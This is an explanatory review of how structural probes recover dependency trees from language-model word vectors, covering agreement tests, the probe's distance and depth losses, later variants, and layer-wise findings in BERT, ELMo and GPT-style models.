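# Structural probes and mechanistic interpretability: what each can show about syntax in language models

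## Syntax trees, word vectors and probes

A structural probe is a small mathematical map used to test whether a sentence's grammatical tree can be read from the geometry of a language model's internal vectors. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict words in running text, and its training normally includes no grammatical trees. Even so, Hewitt and Manning, who introduced the method in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (2019), reported evidence that the language models ELMo and BERT encode whole trees in the geometry of their vectors.

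Mechanistic interpretability tries to establish which components of a network compute a given output, and by what steps. A probe can show that a vector contains information about a syntax tree, but an account of the mechanism has to identify the components that put the information there and those that use it. The probe's own result is also open to dispute. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as still unclear whether such probes detect abstract syntax or heuristic and statistical cues that accompany it.

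### A sentence and its tree

In a dependency tree, every word of the sentence is a node, and every word except the root attaches to exactly one other word, its head. The root is usually the main verb. In the sentence "The keys to the cabinet rust", under Stanford Dependencies, an annotation scheme for English, *rust* is the root, *keys* attaches to *rust* as its subject, *to* attaches to *keys*, *cabinet* attaches to *to*, and each article attaches to its noun.

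The tree distance between two words is the number of edges on the path between them. Their linear distance is how many positions apart they are in the sentence. A word's tree depth is the number of edges between it and the root. The root here is *rust*, so the column of tree distances to *rust* in the table below also gives each word's depth.

| Word | Head | Tree distance to *rust* | Linear distance to *rust* |
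|---|---|---|---|
| The | keys | 2 | 5 |
| keys | rust | 1 | 4 |
| to | keys | 2 | 3 |
| the | cabinet | 4 | 2 |
| cabinet | to | 3 | 1 |
| rust | (root) | 0 | 0 |

*Cabinet* is right next to the verb but three edges away from it in the tree, while *keys* is four positions away but only one edge. The edge counts depend on the scheme. Universal Dependencies, a newer standard, attaches *cabinet* directly to *keys*, which would put it two edges from the verb. Other linguists prefer phrase structure, which groups words into nested phrases instead of linking word to word. Kulmizev and Nivre (2021) point out in *Schrödinger's Tree* that conversion between the two is heuristic and loses information.

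Syntax trees cannot be observed directly. Kulmizev and Nivre distinguish syntactic structure, which is abstract, from the devices that partly encode it, such as word order, function words and inflection. English marks the subject mainly by its position relative to the verb, while Finnish uses a case ending and has largely free word order. Yet a sentence about a dog chasing a cat has much the same structure in both languages. Ambiguity is the plainest evidence for structure beyond word order. In "she saw the man with the telescope", *with* can attach to *saw* or to *man*, so the same string can have two different trees.

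### Agreement and attractors

An English verb in the present tense agrees in number with its subject, as in "the key rusts" and "the keys rust". This is trivial in most sentences because the subject is the noun nearest the verb. In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) built a test from sentences where another noun is closer. In "the keys to the cabinet rust", "cabinet" is an attractor, which is a noun that stands between the subject and verb and differs from the subject in number. A model that makes the verb agree with the most recent noun will write "the keys to the cabinet rusts". A rule that looks back a fixed number of words can also fail, since any number of words can separate a subject from its verb. A syntax tree avoids both problems because the subject noun is one edge from the verb.

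Linzen and colleagues took about 1.35 million examples from Wikipedia, cut each sentence off before a present-tense verb, and trained a network to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. The network was an LSTM, which processes a sentence word by word and carries a running state forward. It erred in only 0.83% of cases, but a version that received only the common nouns, in order, erred in just 4.2%, so about 95% of agreement in ordinary text can be predicted without syntax. The gap was much wider when the last noun before the verb was an attractor, a noun that comes between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number. In those cases the full network's error rate was 6.5% for singular subjects and 5.4% for plural ones, compared with 46.4% for the version given only common nouns. With four attractors in a row, the full network still erred in only 17.6% of cases.

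These results all came from training on verb number itself. An LSTM of the same kind trained only to predict the next word did worse than chance on the hardest sentences, and a far larger Google language model, with about a billion parameters, erred in 28.5% of sentences with a single attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that next-word prediction was not a sufficient training signal for agreement. Gulordava and colleagues contradicted this in 2018, as *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020) recounts, when they found that LSTMs trained only to predict the next word reached high accuracy on agreement in English, Hebrew, Italian and Russian.

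Agreement became the standard test because it is easy to run and has a clear right answer. The experimenter takes a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one respect, and compares two probabilities. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that handles agreement gives *rust* a higher probability than *rusts*, and after "The key to the cabinets" the preference should reverse. Kulmizev and Nivre class such tests as evidence about behaviour. The tests treat the model as a black box, and a model could pass them with a tree inside or with some well-tuned substitute for one. Distinguishing these possibilities requires looking at the model's representations.

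### Word vectors and the parts of a transformer

Neural language models represent words as lists of numbers. Older systems such as word2vec had one fixed vector for each word in the vocabulary. In the models that concern structural probes the vector depends on the context as well, so that *rust* has one vector in a sentence about keys and another in a sentence about paint. A word vector, in this sense, is the list of numbers by which a model represents one word in its context at one layer. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which may be fragments of words.)

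BERT is a transformer, and so are the GPT models and most large language models since. A transformer is a stack of layers of the same design; the version of BERT that Li (2022), in *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models*, describes has twelve. Each word enters the stack as a vector that reflects little more than its identity and position, and each layer adds to it:

new vector = old vector + output of the attention heads + output of the feed-forward block

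An attention head moves information between positions. To update a word's vector, it computes a weight for each word it can draw on, multiplies those words' vectors by a learned matrix, and adds the weighted average of the results to the vector being updated. A head in BERT can draw on words to either side, while a head in a GPT-style model can draw only on the current word and those before it. Each layer has several heads, each with its own weights.

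The feed-forward block, often called the MLP, works on each position separately. It consists of many hidden units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the word's vector and passes it through a nonlinear function. It then multiplies its own fixed list of numbers by the result and adds the scaled list to the vector.

Because heads and neurons alike only add, the vector at each position is a running total to which every component below has contributed and from which every component above draws. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. (Models also rescale the vector between steps, which changes the arithmetic but not the general picture.)

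A GPT-style model predicts the verb after *the keys to the cabinet* from the vector at *cabinet*, the last word so far. The information that *keys* is plural has to reach that position from three places to the left, and only attention heads can carry it, since everything else in a layer handles one position at a time. It then shares the vector with whatever else the model has recorded about *cabinet*. It need not have its own coordinate, and may instead lie along a direction that mixes hundreds of coordinates, or in a subspace spanned by several such directions. This is why researchers cannot find grammar simply by reading the vector's numbers.

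### What a probe is

A probe is a small supervised model that predicts a property from the fixed word vectors of another model. Belinkov (2021) describes the general procedure in *Probing Classifiers*. The researcher runs sentences through a trained model and stores the vectors from one layer. Human annotators or an automatic tool have labelled the same sentences with a property such as part of speech, so the correct label for the vector at *keys* would be "noun". The researcher then trains a classifier to predict the labels from the vectors, without altering the original model, and measures the classifier's accuracy on sentences held back from training. Belinkov traces the approach to 2015 work on fixed word vectors.

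To identify a relation between two words, such as *keys* being the subject of *rust*, the classifier can receive both vectors joined end to end. A probe of this kind resembles a parser, a program that assigns trees to sentences. According to *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021), the main difference is the researcher's intent. Researchers build parsers to get the best possible trees, but they build probes to learn what the vectors already contain. Probes therefore tend to be simple, often linear, with few parameters. A powerful classifier might work out the grammar by itself from traces of the words, and its success would then be evidence about the classifier rather than the vectors.

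In *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post that accompanied the 2019 paper, Hewitt cautions that a good score shows only that the model encodes a phenomenon in a form this kind of probe can extract, which doesn't settle whether the model has learned the phenomenon.

### Decodable, used, computed

Three claims about a property and a model are easy to run together, and each needs its own evidence.

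A property is *decodable* when a probe can predict it from the model's activations, the numbers that the model computes as it processes a sentence. High probing accuracy, with suitable controls, supports only the claim that the property is decodable. A low score is weak evidence against decodability, since the model may encode the property in a form that the probe cannot express.

A represented property is *causally used* when changing it alters the model's output in the expected way. To test this, the researcher has to change an internal activation and observe what the model then predicts. If one could turn "plural subject" into "singular subject" in the vector at *cabinet* without changing anything else, a model that uses the property should shift from *rust* towards *rusts*. Belinkov regards the lack of any such intervention as a main limitation of ordinary probing. The researcher trains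 the model and the probe separately, and scoring the probe does not involve the task that the model was trained for.

A *mechanism computes* the property when identified components derive it from the words by identified steps. This is a stronger condition than causal use, because changing a subspace can change the verb without showing which heads brought the information there or which neurons acted on it. A set of components and connections that together account for a behaviour is usually called a circuit.

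A probe can perfectly decode a syntactic feature that the model never uses. Suppose a next-word model has 500 numbers in each vector, and the one in position 212 is 1 when the subject of the current clause is plural and 0 when it is singular. Suppose also that every later component multiplies that value by zero, and that the model makes each verb agree with the nearest noun, whose grammatical number it stores elsewhere. After "The keys to the cabinet", a probe would always return "plural", but the model would prefer *rusts* to *rust*. Changing the value in position 212 would not affect the output.

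### Probes for labels, 2016 to 2018

Real vectors contain information that nobody planned to put there. Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, probed sentence vectors for the length of the sentence, whether a given word occurred in it, and which of two words came first. One type of sentence vector was just the average of the sentence's word vectors. Although an average doesn't directly record how many items went into it, a classifier sorted these vectors into eight length classes with 45 to 65% accuracy, compared with 20% for always choosing the most common class. This seems to be mostly because the numbers in word vectors scatter around zero, so averaging more of them gives a vector closer to zero, which the classifier can use to predict length.

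Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017), in *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, studied single words. They trained translation systems, froze the encoder (the part that processes the source sentence), and trained a classifier with one hidden layer to predict each word's part of speech and its morphology, such as number or case. Predictions were better from the encoder's first layer than from its second, although the second layer improved translations in their Arabic–Hebrew system. They took this as a sign that lower layers deal more with the form of words and higher layers more with meaning. Comparing layers in this way is still common in probing.

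*What you can cram into a single vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) came closest in these years to testing for tree structure. It introduced ten tasks for sentence vectors, one of which was to predict the depth of a sentence's phrase-structure tree, from 5 to 12, on sentences sampled so that length would not reveal the answer. Always choosing the most common depth scores 17.9%. A translation model reached 52.3%, the best result among encoders not trained to produce parses. The same architecture with random weights and pretrained word vectors reached 46.2%, so translation training accounted for only about six points.

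Their subject-number task has a similar problem. Averaged word vectors still scored 82.1%, although they don't record which noun is the subject. In about three quarters of the test sentences, the subject has the same number as most of the nouns, so a classifier that counts plurals will usually be right. A probe can therefore succeed without identifying the subject, just as a language model can on the easy agreement sentences.

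Even with better controls, these tasks could not test for trees, because their answers contain too little information. Six words can form 1,296 different trees, even before one word is chosen as the root, and a depth class sorts those trees into at most eight groups. Part-of-speech labels also fail to distinguish between trees, since every word in "she saw the man with the telescope" keeps its label whether *with* attaches to *saw* or *man*. A classifier for pairs of words comes closer, but the researcher supplies each pair, and the separate answers need not form a single tree. Hewitt and Manning started from the objection that existing methods did not test whether a model represents entire syntax trees. Their probe has to account for the distance between every two words of a sentence at once, which means fifteen pairs in the example about the keys. These distances determine every edge of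 the tree, because the edges are the pairs at distance one.

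## How the structural probe works

### From word vectors to a tree

Like other probes, a structural probe trains on word vectors from one layer of a frozen language model. Its labels come from a treebank, a corpus of sentences annotated with syntax trees. Hewitt and Manning used the Penn Treebank, a collection of parsed English newspaper text, and trained a separate probe for each layer. When BERT split a word into fragments, they averaged the fragments' vectors.

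Write hᵢ for the vector of the i-th word in the sentence. In the smaller version of BERT this is a list of 768 numbers, and in the larger version a list of 1,024. The probe is a single matrix B that turns each list into another, of the same length or shorter. The squared distance between two words is then

d(i,j)² = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

The probe computes the distance between two vectors by subtracting one from the other, multiplying the difference by B, and adding up the squares of the numbers in the result. Training adjusts only the entries of B. Whatever their values, the distance is never negative and is the same in both directions, as tree distance is. Learning B amounts to choosing a new way to measure length in the model's vector space, one that ignores some directions and stretches others.

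Training compares these squared distances with the tree distances, written d_T(i,j), for every pair of words in every training sentence:

loss = sum over sentences of (1/n²) × sum over pairs of |d_T(i,j) − d(i,j)²|

A sentence of n words has n² ordered pairs of words, so dividing by n² turns the sum into an average. Without this division, a 40-word sentence would contribute 1,600 terms and a six-word sentence only 36, so B would mostly fit the long sentences. Gradient descent then changes B in small steps that reduce the loss. Hewitt and Manning trained B for up to 40 passes through the training data, and divided the step size by ten whenever the loss on a separate set of sentences failed to reach a new low.

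The probe produces a distance for every pair of words in a new sentence, but these are numbers like 0.8 or 2.3, so researchers can't recover the tree by looking for pairs at distance one. They instead compute the minimum spanning tree, which connects all the words with the smallest total distance. Prim's algorithm builds this tree by starting from any word and repeatedly adding the unconnected word that is closest to one already connected. The distances needn't be accurate for this to work, because the correct ordering of the distances is enough to recover the tree, as Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*.

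Two scores measure the result. UUAS, the undirected unlabelled attachment score, is the percentage of the true tree's edges that the recovered tree contains. Hewitt and Manning got about 80% for BERT. The distance Spearman score, or DSpr, is the rank correlation between predicted and true distances, so it depends on every pair of words, not just those joined by an edge.

### Depth and the direction of edges

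A distance has no direction. The recovered tree may contain an edge between *keys* and *rust*, but it doesn't show which of the two is the head. Hewitt and Manning therefore trained a second matrix, also written B, to predict each word's depth from the squared length of its transformed vector:

depth(i) = ‖Bhᵢ‖²

The loss is again an absolute difference, now averaged over the n words of the sentence. Two words joined by an edge differ in depth by one, and the shallower word is the head. The root has depth zero, so its transformed vector should lie at the origin.

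In *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020) combined the distance and depth probes to extract directed trees in 13 languages. Their algorithm makes the word with the smallest predicted depth the root and rules out every edge from a deeper head to a shallower dependent. From the remaining edges, it picks the tree with the smallest total distance.

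Once the root of an undirected tree is known, every edge must point away from it, so the probe doesn't need the depth of each word to direct the edges. *Probing for Labeled Dependency Trees* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank, 2022) uses this fact in a probe called DepProbe, which replaces the depth matrix with a linear classifier over 37 grammatical relations, including "root". The word with the highest score for "root" becomes the root, and every other word gets its most probable label other than "root". The probe can label words instead of edges because each word has only one head.

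Across 13 languages, DepProbe found the right head for 67% of words on average, and both the right head and the right relation for 60%. Its score for heads was about three points below that of the method of Kulmizev and colleagues. A full parser, which also retrained the language model, reached 91% and 88% on the same two measures, but it adjusted 183 million parameters, compared with about 127,000 for DepProbe.

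### The example sentence in coordinates

We can write down vectors that fit the tree for "The keys to the cabinet rust" perfectly. *Rust* is at the origin, and each of the five edges has its own axis, e₁ to e₅. Every other word is one unit away from its head along the axis of the edge between them, so *keys* = e₁, *to* = e₁ + e₃ and *cabinet* = e₁ + e₃ + e₄. The table also has a sixth axis, explained below.

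| Word | e₁ (rust–keys) | e₂ (keys–The) | e₃ (keys–to) | e₄ (to–cabinet) | e₅ (cabinet–the) | Squared length on e₁–e₅ | Sixth axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| keys | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| to | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| the | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| cabinet | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| rust | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the first five axes every coordinate is 0 or 1, so the squared distance between two words is the number of axes on which they differ. Each of those axes corresponds to one edge on the path between the words in the tree. *Keys* and *cabinet* differ on e₃ and e₄, so their squared distance is 2, which is also their tree distance. *Cabinet* and *rust* are neighbours in the sentence but differ on three axes, and the two articles differ on four. The squared length of each word's vector equals the word's depth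 in the tree, so the same points also satisfy the depth probe.

Real word vectors also contain a lot of information unrelated to the tree. Suppose the sixth axis records part of speech, with a 2 for nouns and a 0 for everything else. This adds 4 to the squared distance between a noun and a non-noun. All five edges in this tree join a noun to a non-noun, so their squared lengths grow from 1 to 5. The squared distance between *keys* and *cabinet* stays at 2, as does the one between *rust* and *to*. A minimum spanning tree computed from the raw vectors has four edges of squared length 2, all of them wrong, and one correct edge of squared length 5. Its UUAS is 20%.

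The probe can correct this with a five-by-six matrix B that has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying by B keeps the first five numbers and drops the sixth, which recovers the correct tree. In a real model, the useful directions would not line up with single coordinates, so B would have to rotate the space before dropping anything. It would also have to stretch any direction that the model stores on too small a scale.

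### One matrix for every sentence

Finding such a B for one sentence proves almost nothing. Six vectors of 768 numbers each are nearly always linearly independent, so a linear map can send them to any six points, whether those in the table or ones that encode a wrong tree.

The structural probe tests a much stronger claim, because the same B has to work for all sentences, including those it was not fitted to. A square B for the smaller BERT has 589,824 entries, all fixed before testing, so an axis used for the edge between *rust* and *keys* cannot be reassigned for a sentence about paint. The model's vectors have to be arranged so that one linear map recovers the tree for every sentence. Hewitt and Manning describe this as a global property of the vector space and compare it to the finding that older word vectors encode analogies as constant offsets.

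The claim also covers the distance between every pair of words, not just which words are attached. This makes the test less sensitive to disputes about annotation. Under Universal Dependencies, *cabinet* attaches directly to *keys*, and *to* attaches to *cabinet*. If direction is ignored, only one of the five edges in the example changes, with *keys*–*cabinet* replacing *keys*–*to*. The edge between *to* and *cabinet* reverses direction, and the distance between any two words changes by at most one step.

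### Why the distance is squared

Hewitt and Manning found that fitting squared distances consistently worked better than fitting plain ones, but left the reason open. The choice affects whether an exact fit is possible. It makes no difference when reading a tree off the distances, because taking square roots doesn't change their order.

Plain distance can equal tree distance only when the tree is a chain with no branches, however many dimensions the space has. In the example, *keys* has three neighbours, *The*, *to* and *rust*. Each is 1 away from *keys* in the tree, and any two of them are 2 apart. If plain distances matched these, going from *The* to *rust* through *keys* would be no longer than going directly, so *keys* would have to be the midpoint between them. For the same reason, *keys* would be the midpoint between *The* and *to*. But the line from *The* through *keys* reaches only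 one point 1 unit beyond *keys*, so *rust* and *to* would coincide when they should be 2 apart.

This proof comes from Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), who set out to explain the squared distance in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*. With squaring, the three neighbours need to be only √2 apart, like the three corners of a cube that are joined by edges to a fourth. They show that the construction in the table works for any tree. Each child sits one unit from its parent along a new axis, so a path of m edges is m perpendicular unit steps. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance between its ends is m. A tree of n words needs n − 1 axes.

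Coenen and colleagues also considered powers below 2, but none works for every tree, because each limits how many neighbours a node can have. If a node is at the origin, its k neighbours are vectors of length 1. However they are arranged, at least two are no further apart than √(2 + 2/(k − 1)), which approaches √2 as k grows. Any given power below 2 requires every pair of neighbours to be further apart than √2 by a fixed amount. With a power of 1.5, five neighbours are already too many. Powers above 2 permit exact embeddings, but Coenen and colleagues know of no simple description of their shape.

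A model could represent a tree without a separate axis for every edge by offsetting each word from its head by a random vector of about unit length. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so squared distances between words would be close to their distances in the tree. To place a word, the model would need only the position of its head.

This shows that squared distance is a natural target, but not that BERT builds trees this way. When Coenen and colleagues applied a trained probe to layer 16 of the larger BERT, the average squared length of an edge varied with the grammatical relation, from about 1.2 for relations such as verb and particle to about 2.5 for others, including passive auxiliaries. An exact embedding would give 1 for every relation. The researchers suggest that BERT's representation of syntax may have a quantitative side that dependency grammar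 lacks.

### The same matrix trained as a parser

The original loss asks for the right distance between every two words, which is more than one needs to recover a tree. Hall Maudslay and colleagues kept the distance formula and the matrix B but replaced the loss with one from the parsing literature, that of the structured perceptron:

loss = total distance along the true tree − total distance along the minimum spanning tree

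With the sixth axis left in, the true tree in the example has a total squared length of 25 and the minimum spanning tree has a total of 13, so the loss is 12. Once B removes that axis, the two trees are the same and the loss is zero. The loss would still be zero if every distance were three times too large, or if the longer distances were in the wrong order, as long as the true edges still connected the words with the smallest total squared length.

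They compared the two methods on the last layer of multilingual BERT, a version trained on 104 languages. The parser had the higher UUAS in seven of nine languages, leading by 11.1 points in English, while the structural probe had the higher DSpr in all nine. Each method generally did better on the score closest to its own training objective. When they instead measured distances along the recovered trees, the average difference in DSpr shrank to 0.0006.

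Hall Maudslay and colleagues tentatively recommend UUAS, which is better understood, and conclude that the parser is the better tool for probing syntax. A reviewer objected that building the tree into the loss makes it impossible to test whether the probe discovered trees on its own. They replied that the structural probe trains on the same trees, converted into distances. That seems right, but the two losses still test different hypotheses. Hewitt and Manning had already conceded that a more powerful probe would parse better, and defended their own as a test of a deliberately strict claim about geometry. The parser's better performance shows that a low UUAS from the structural probe can understate how much of the tree a linear map could recover.

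### A non-linear kernel

White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, questioned the assumption that the map should be linear. They replaced the dot product behind the distance formula with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two vectors are. This adds no trainable parameters. Their most successful choice, the radial-basis function (RBF) kernel, gives

d(i,j)² = 2 − 2 exp(−‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² / 2σ²)

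where σ sets the scale. The result is close to 0 for nearby words and never exceeds 2, however far apart they are. The scores below are for multilingual BERT.

| Language | UUAS, linear | UUAS, RBF | DSpr, linear | DSpr, RBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 58.39 | 60.99 | 0.674 | 0.694 |
| English | 57.96 | 62.77 | 0.738 | 0.721 |
| Finnish | 59.90 | 63.08 | 0.756 | 0.738 |
| Korean | 68.63 | 71.87 | 0.703 | 0.692 |
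| Tamil | 48.52 | 56.96 | 0.512 | 0.538 |
| Turkish | 58.87 | 61.67 | 0.678 | 0.684 |

With the RBF kernel, UUAS rose in all six languages, but DSpr fell in three. Two other kernels brought no consistent improvement. White and colleagues infer that BERT encodes at least part of its syntax non-linearly. They also note that, if all the transformed vectors have the same length, the RBF kernel closely resembles the formula for attention weights, which might explain why it suits BERT.

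The inference doesn't follow from these scores. The RBF distance increases whenever ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² increases, so for any given B the two probes rank word pairs in the same order. UUAS and DSpr depend only on that order, so a linear probe with the RBF probe's matrix would recover the same trees. The kernel does change which B training finds. Its distances level off at 2, so distant pairs have little influence on B, which White and colleagues offer as a partial explanation for the better UUAS and weaker DSpr. The gain looks much like the parser's and is compatible with a linear encoding.

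### Separating rotation from scaling

Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, left the hypothesis alone and rewrote the matrix. Any B is equivalent to a rotation, followed by a separate stretch along each axis, followed by another rotation. The last rotation has no effect on distances, so their probe learns only the first rotation and the list of stretch factors. On the larger BERT it scored 82.47 UUAS, compared with 82.29 for the ordinary probe, which is what one would expect from two forms of the same function. (These figures aren't comparable with those for multilingual BERT, which come from a different model, layer and selection of sentences.)

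The advantage is that the stretch factors show which directions matter. In the worked example, five factors would be one and the other would be zero. For tree distance in BERT, all but 189 of the 1,024 factors shrank to nearly zero. For depth, with a penalty that favours few directions, a single direction gave a rank correlation of 0.822 with true depth, compared with 0.858 for the unpenalised probe.

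Several tasks can also share one rotation while each keeps its own stretch factors. Training distance and depth together produced directed trees with the correct head for 77.51% of words, though UUAS dropped to 80.86. Limisiewicz and Mareček added tasks based on WordNet, a database that arranges nouns and verbs from general to specific. At layer 16, the WordNet and dependency tasks shared no directions, which suggests that BERT represents the two kinds of structure separately.

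### Adding the type and direction of edges

The distance between two words is the same in either order, so the structural probe cannot distinguish "the cat chases the mouse" from "the mouse chases the cat" by distance alone. In *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024) proposed that the direction of the difference vector B(hᵢ − hⱼ) encodes the missing information. Under their hypothesis, all edges from verbs to subjects point roughly the same way, and edges of different types are perpendicular.

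The polar probe is still a single matrix. Its loss is the structural probe's loss plus a term that compares pairs of edges by the cosine of the angle between them. The target cosine is 1 for edges of the same type and 0 for edges of different types. After training, averaging the edges of each type gives a typical vector for that type. A new edge gets the type whose typical vector is most nearly parallel to it, and the sign of the cosine shows which word is the head.

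The two terms of the loss can't both reach zero, so the polar code can only be approximate. An exact distance embedding makes every edge in a sentence perpendicular to every other, while the polar hypothesis makes edges of the same type parallel. In the example, parallel edges for the two articles would put *The* and *the* at a squared distance of 2 instead of 4, although the distances would still give the correct tree. The conflict is worse in "big red keys", where both adjectives attach to *keys* by the same relation, so parallel edges of equal length would put *big* and *red* at the same point.

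The compromise seems to do little harm in practice, since the polar probe matched the structural probe's UUAS on English web text. Diego-Simón and colleagues also measured how often a pair of edges of the same type had a higher cosine than a pair of different types, where chance is 50%. The polar probe reached 95% and the structural probe 74%. The raw vectors, without a probe, reached 80%, probably because words of the same part of speech cluster together and the parts of speech of two words often indicate their relation. A polar probe trained on a model with random weights stayed at 50%.

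The stricter test is the labelled attachment score, the percentage of words for which both the head and the relation are correct. At layer 16, the polar probe scored 70.2 on the larger BERT and lower on two GPT-style models, with 60.6 on Mistral-7B and 62.9 on Llama-2-7B.

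## What structural probes found in language models

### The 2019 results

Hewitt and Manning tested the English models ELMo, BERT-base and BERT-large. ELMo computes a vector for each word from its spelling alone (layer 0), then passes these vectors through two LSTM layers that read the sentence in both directions. BERT-base has 12 layers and BERT-large has 24. Hewitt and Manning trained and tested their probes on the standard splits of the Penn Treebank.

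A UUAS of 80% means little unless we know how much of a tree a probe could recover from a representation that doesn't really capture syntax. Hewitt and Manning therefore compared the models with four baselines, which contain information that would help a parser but should not be enough for parsing.

The simplest baseline joins each word to the next in a chain. It uses only word order, and it scores 48.9% because English words often attach to a neighbour. In "The keys to the cabinet rust", it would get three of the five edges right but miss the one between *keys* and *rust*.

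In ELMo's layer 0, a word has the same vector wherever it occurs, so probing that layer tests whether word identity is enough. The probe scored 26.8%, worse than the chain. If *the* occurs twice in a sentence, the two vectors are identical, so any probe must put them at distance zero and the spanning tree will join them.

Another baseline adds crude context to layer 0 by giving each word a weighted average of all the vectors in the sentence, with the weight halving for each step away from the word. It scored 51.7%, so knowing roughly which words are nearby doesn't help much either.

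The strongest baseline passes layer 0 through an LSTM layer of the same size as ELMo's but with random weights. It tests whether the probe can learn to parse from any vectors that mix in enough context. It reached 59.8%, mostly with trees that differed from the chain in simple ways.

| Vectors | UUAS (%) | Distance correlation (DSpr) | Root found (%) | Depth correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-order chain | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 | 0.27 |
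| ELMo, layer 0 | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| Weighted average of layer 0 | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| Untrained recurrent layer | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 | 0.75 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 | 0.87 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 | 0.87 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 | 0.88 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1 | 0.89 |

ELMo's first trained layer scores 17 points higher than its untrained counterpart. This gap is better evidence than the 77% score that training on text arranged the vectors in a tree-like way. The comparison didn't include an untrained BERT, but *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (Chi, Hewitt and Manning, 2020) later reported that the multilingual version scored 57.4% on English with random attention layers and 80.1% when trained.

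The depth scores need more caution. The probe on BERT-large found the root of nine sentences in ten, but a probe on ELMo's layer 0, which represents each word without its context, found more than half. This is probably because the root is usually a verb, so a probe can do fairly well by giving verbs short vectors.

Hewitt and Manning state that their study tests only one strict hypothesis about geometry, so a model could fail the test and still represent syntax in another form. They developed the hypothesis on LSTM models such as ELMo and applied it to BERT unchanged, so BERT's higher scores don't come from tailoring the probe to transformers.

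### How much of the vector the tree needs

Giving the matrix B fewer rows limits the number of dimensions in the transformed space. In all three models, Hewitt and Manning found no further gain in UUAS beyond 64 or 128 dimensions, a small part of the full vector. They thought it curious that such different models needed about the same number, but did not explain why. Perhaps 64 dimensions are enough because an exact embedding that uses n − 1 axes for an n-word sentence could fit any sentence of up to 65 words.

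Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, needed far fewer dimensions. They projected the vectors of ELMo and BERT-base onto a small number of dimensions, then trained a small non-linear network to predict which word was the head of which. Between 13 and 21 dimensions were enough to come within five percentage points of the best accuracy in the contextual layers they tested. Their task is easier in one respect, because the network has to find only the edges, not every distance. The low number may not be specific to syntax. When they assigned heads by an arbitrary rule, 9 to 23 dimensions were enough, though they suspect that this control was too easy.

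These subspaces have few dimensions, but each involves many of the vector's coordinates. Hernandez and Andreas found that ten directions or fewer were enough for parts of speech and grammatical relations, but that they needed more than half of the coordinates when they could only keep or drop them individually. Someone searching for a few "grammar coordinates" in these models would therefore miss most of what the probe can read.

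### Which layers, and in what order

Structural probes recover syntax trees best from layers near the middle of the network or a little above it. The peak was at layer 7 of 12 in BERT-base and layer 15 of 24 in BERT-large. In multilingual BERT, Chi and colleagues and Kulmizev and colleagues both found it at layers 7 and 8 in almost every language they tried. Kulmizev and colleagues note that earlier work with a different kind of probe had placed dependency syntax lower, at layers 5 and 6. They also got their best overall scores from a weighted average of all layers, so no single layer contains everything the probe can use. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review that codes 56 probing studies by the location of their best results, cautions that researchers draw the line between "middle" and "upper" layers differently.

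More recent GPT-style models have a similar profile. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, trained probes on 13 of them, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. UUAS rose to a plateau in the middle layers, peaking between 56% and 67%, then declined moderately towards the output. These scores are lower than BERT's in 2019, but they come from web text and a different annotation scheme. The models are also at a disadvantage to BERT because they compute the vector at *keys* before *rust* has appeared.

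A layer profile for whole trees doesn't show which parts of the tree become readable first. *Derivational Probing* (Someya et al., 2025) separated the edges between the root verb and its direct dependents, called macro-syntactic, from the edges inside each phrase, called micro-syntactic. In the keys example, only *keys*–*rust* is a macro edge; the other four are inside the subject phrase.

They used 50,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia with automatically produced trees. For each layer they took a weighted average of the vectors from layer 0 up to that layer, trained a structural probe on it, and measured UUAS separately for each part of the tree. They then calculated an expected layer:

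expected layer = sum over layers of (layer number × gain in UUAS at that layer) / total gain

Suppose the UUAS for subject phrases starts at 50%, rises to 80% at layer 1 and 90% at layer 2, and then stays there. The expected layer is (1 × 30 + 2 × 10) / 40 = 1.25.

In both versions of BERT, the macro edges had the highest expected layer in all four sentence types. Someya and colleagues conclude that BERT builds trees from the bottom up, completing phrases before attaching them to the verb. In GPT-2, the two kinds of edge had similar expected layers, which suggests that they form in parallel.

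BERT could also produce much the same expected layers by resolving short edges before long ones, without working bottom-up. Edges inside a phrase tend to be short, while an edge to the verb often crosses a whole phrase. Linear distance affects how well probes recover an edge, as *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) documents for individual relations.

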